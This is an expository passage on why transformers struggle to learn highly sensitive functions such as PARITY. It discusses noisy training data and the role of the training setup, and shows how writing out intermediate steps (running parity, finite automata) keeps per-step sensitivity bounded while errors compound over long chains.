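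The paper proves that for random functions of enough bits, the best predictor from noisy strings is, on average, less sensitive than the true function. In its experiments on functions where the two differ, transformers converged to the less sensitive predictor. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one token at a time, also failed to learn the true function, but they overfit the training data instead. For several commonly studied functions, the transformers learned the true function despite the noise.

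The training setup, as well as low sensitivity, influences what a model learns. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with MLPs on noisy parities of $k$ bits under the same conditions, varying the size of the data set and the training budget. It cites a finding by Charton and Kempe that, for a fixed training budget, transformers can learn some algorithmic tasks better from a small data set with repeated examples than from a large one used once. Failure to learn a function with one training setup therefore does not show that the model cannot learn it.

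### Writing out the steps

PARITY becomes much easier if the model writes down intermediate results, as in chain-of-thought reasoning. Let $t_i$ record whether the first $i$ bits contain an odd number of 1s, starting from $t_0=0$. Then

$$t_i=x_i\oplus t_{i-1},$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each step depends on two bits, so its sensitivity is 2 at any length. Hahn and Rofin prove a similar result for every finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If a transformer writes down the state after each symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays bounded as the input grows.

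They tested this with a small transformer that wrote out the running parity. Its sharpness hardly rose with string length and was still low at about 300 bits. This fits earlier findings that transformers learn PARITY well when they can write down intermediate steps.

The final answer is as sensitive as before, since flipping the first bit flips every later $t_i$. But no single pass has to produce all of this sensitivity. Selecting a token at each step turns a moderate lead in the logits into a full difference in the next input. With greedy decoding, this selection is discontinuous, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Hahn's $1/n$ limit applies to each pass but not to the whole chain.

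Each step still has to find the right bit $x_i$ among all the others, which is the same kind of task as FIRST. With fixed weights and $\varepsilon>0$, the confidence of this step also declines once the string is long enough. Writing out the steps therefore replaces a function that transformers fail to learn at 100 bits with one they learn easily at that length, but it does not remove the limit for unbounded inputs. It also adds chances for mistakes. If each of 300 steps is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the model gets them all right only 74% of the time.
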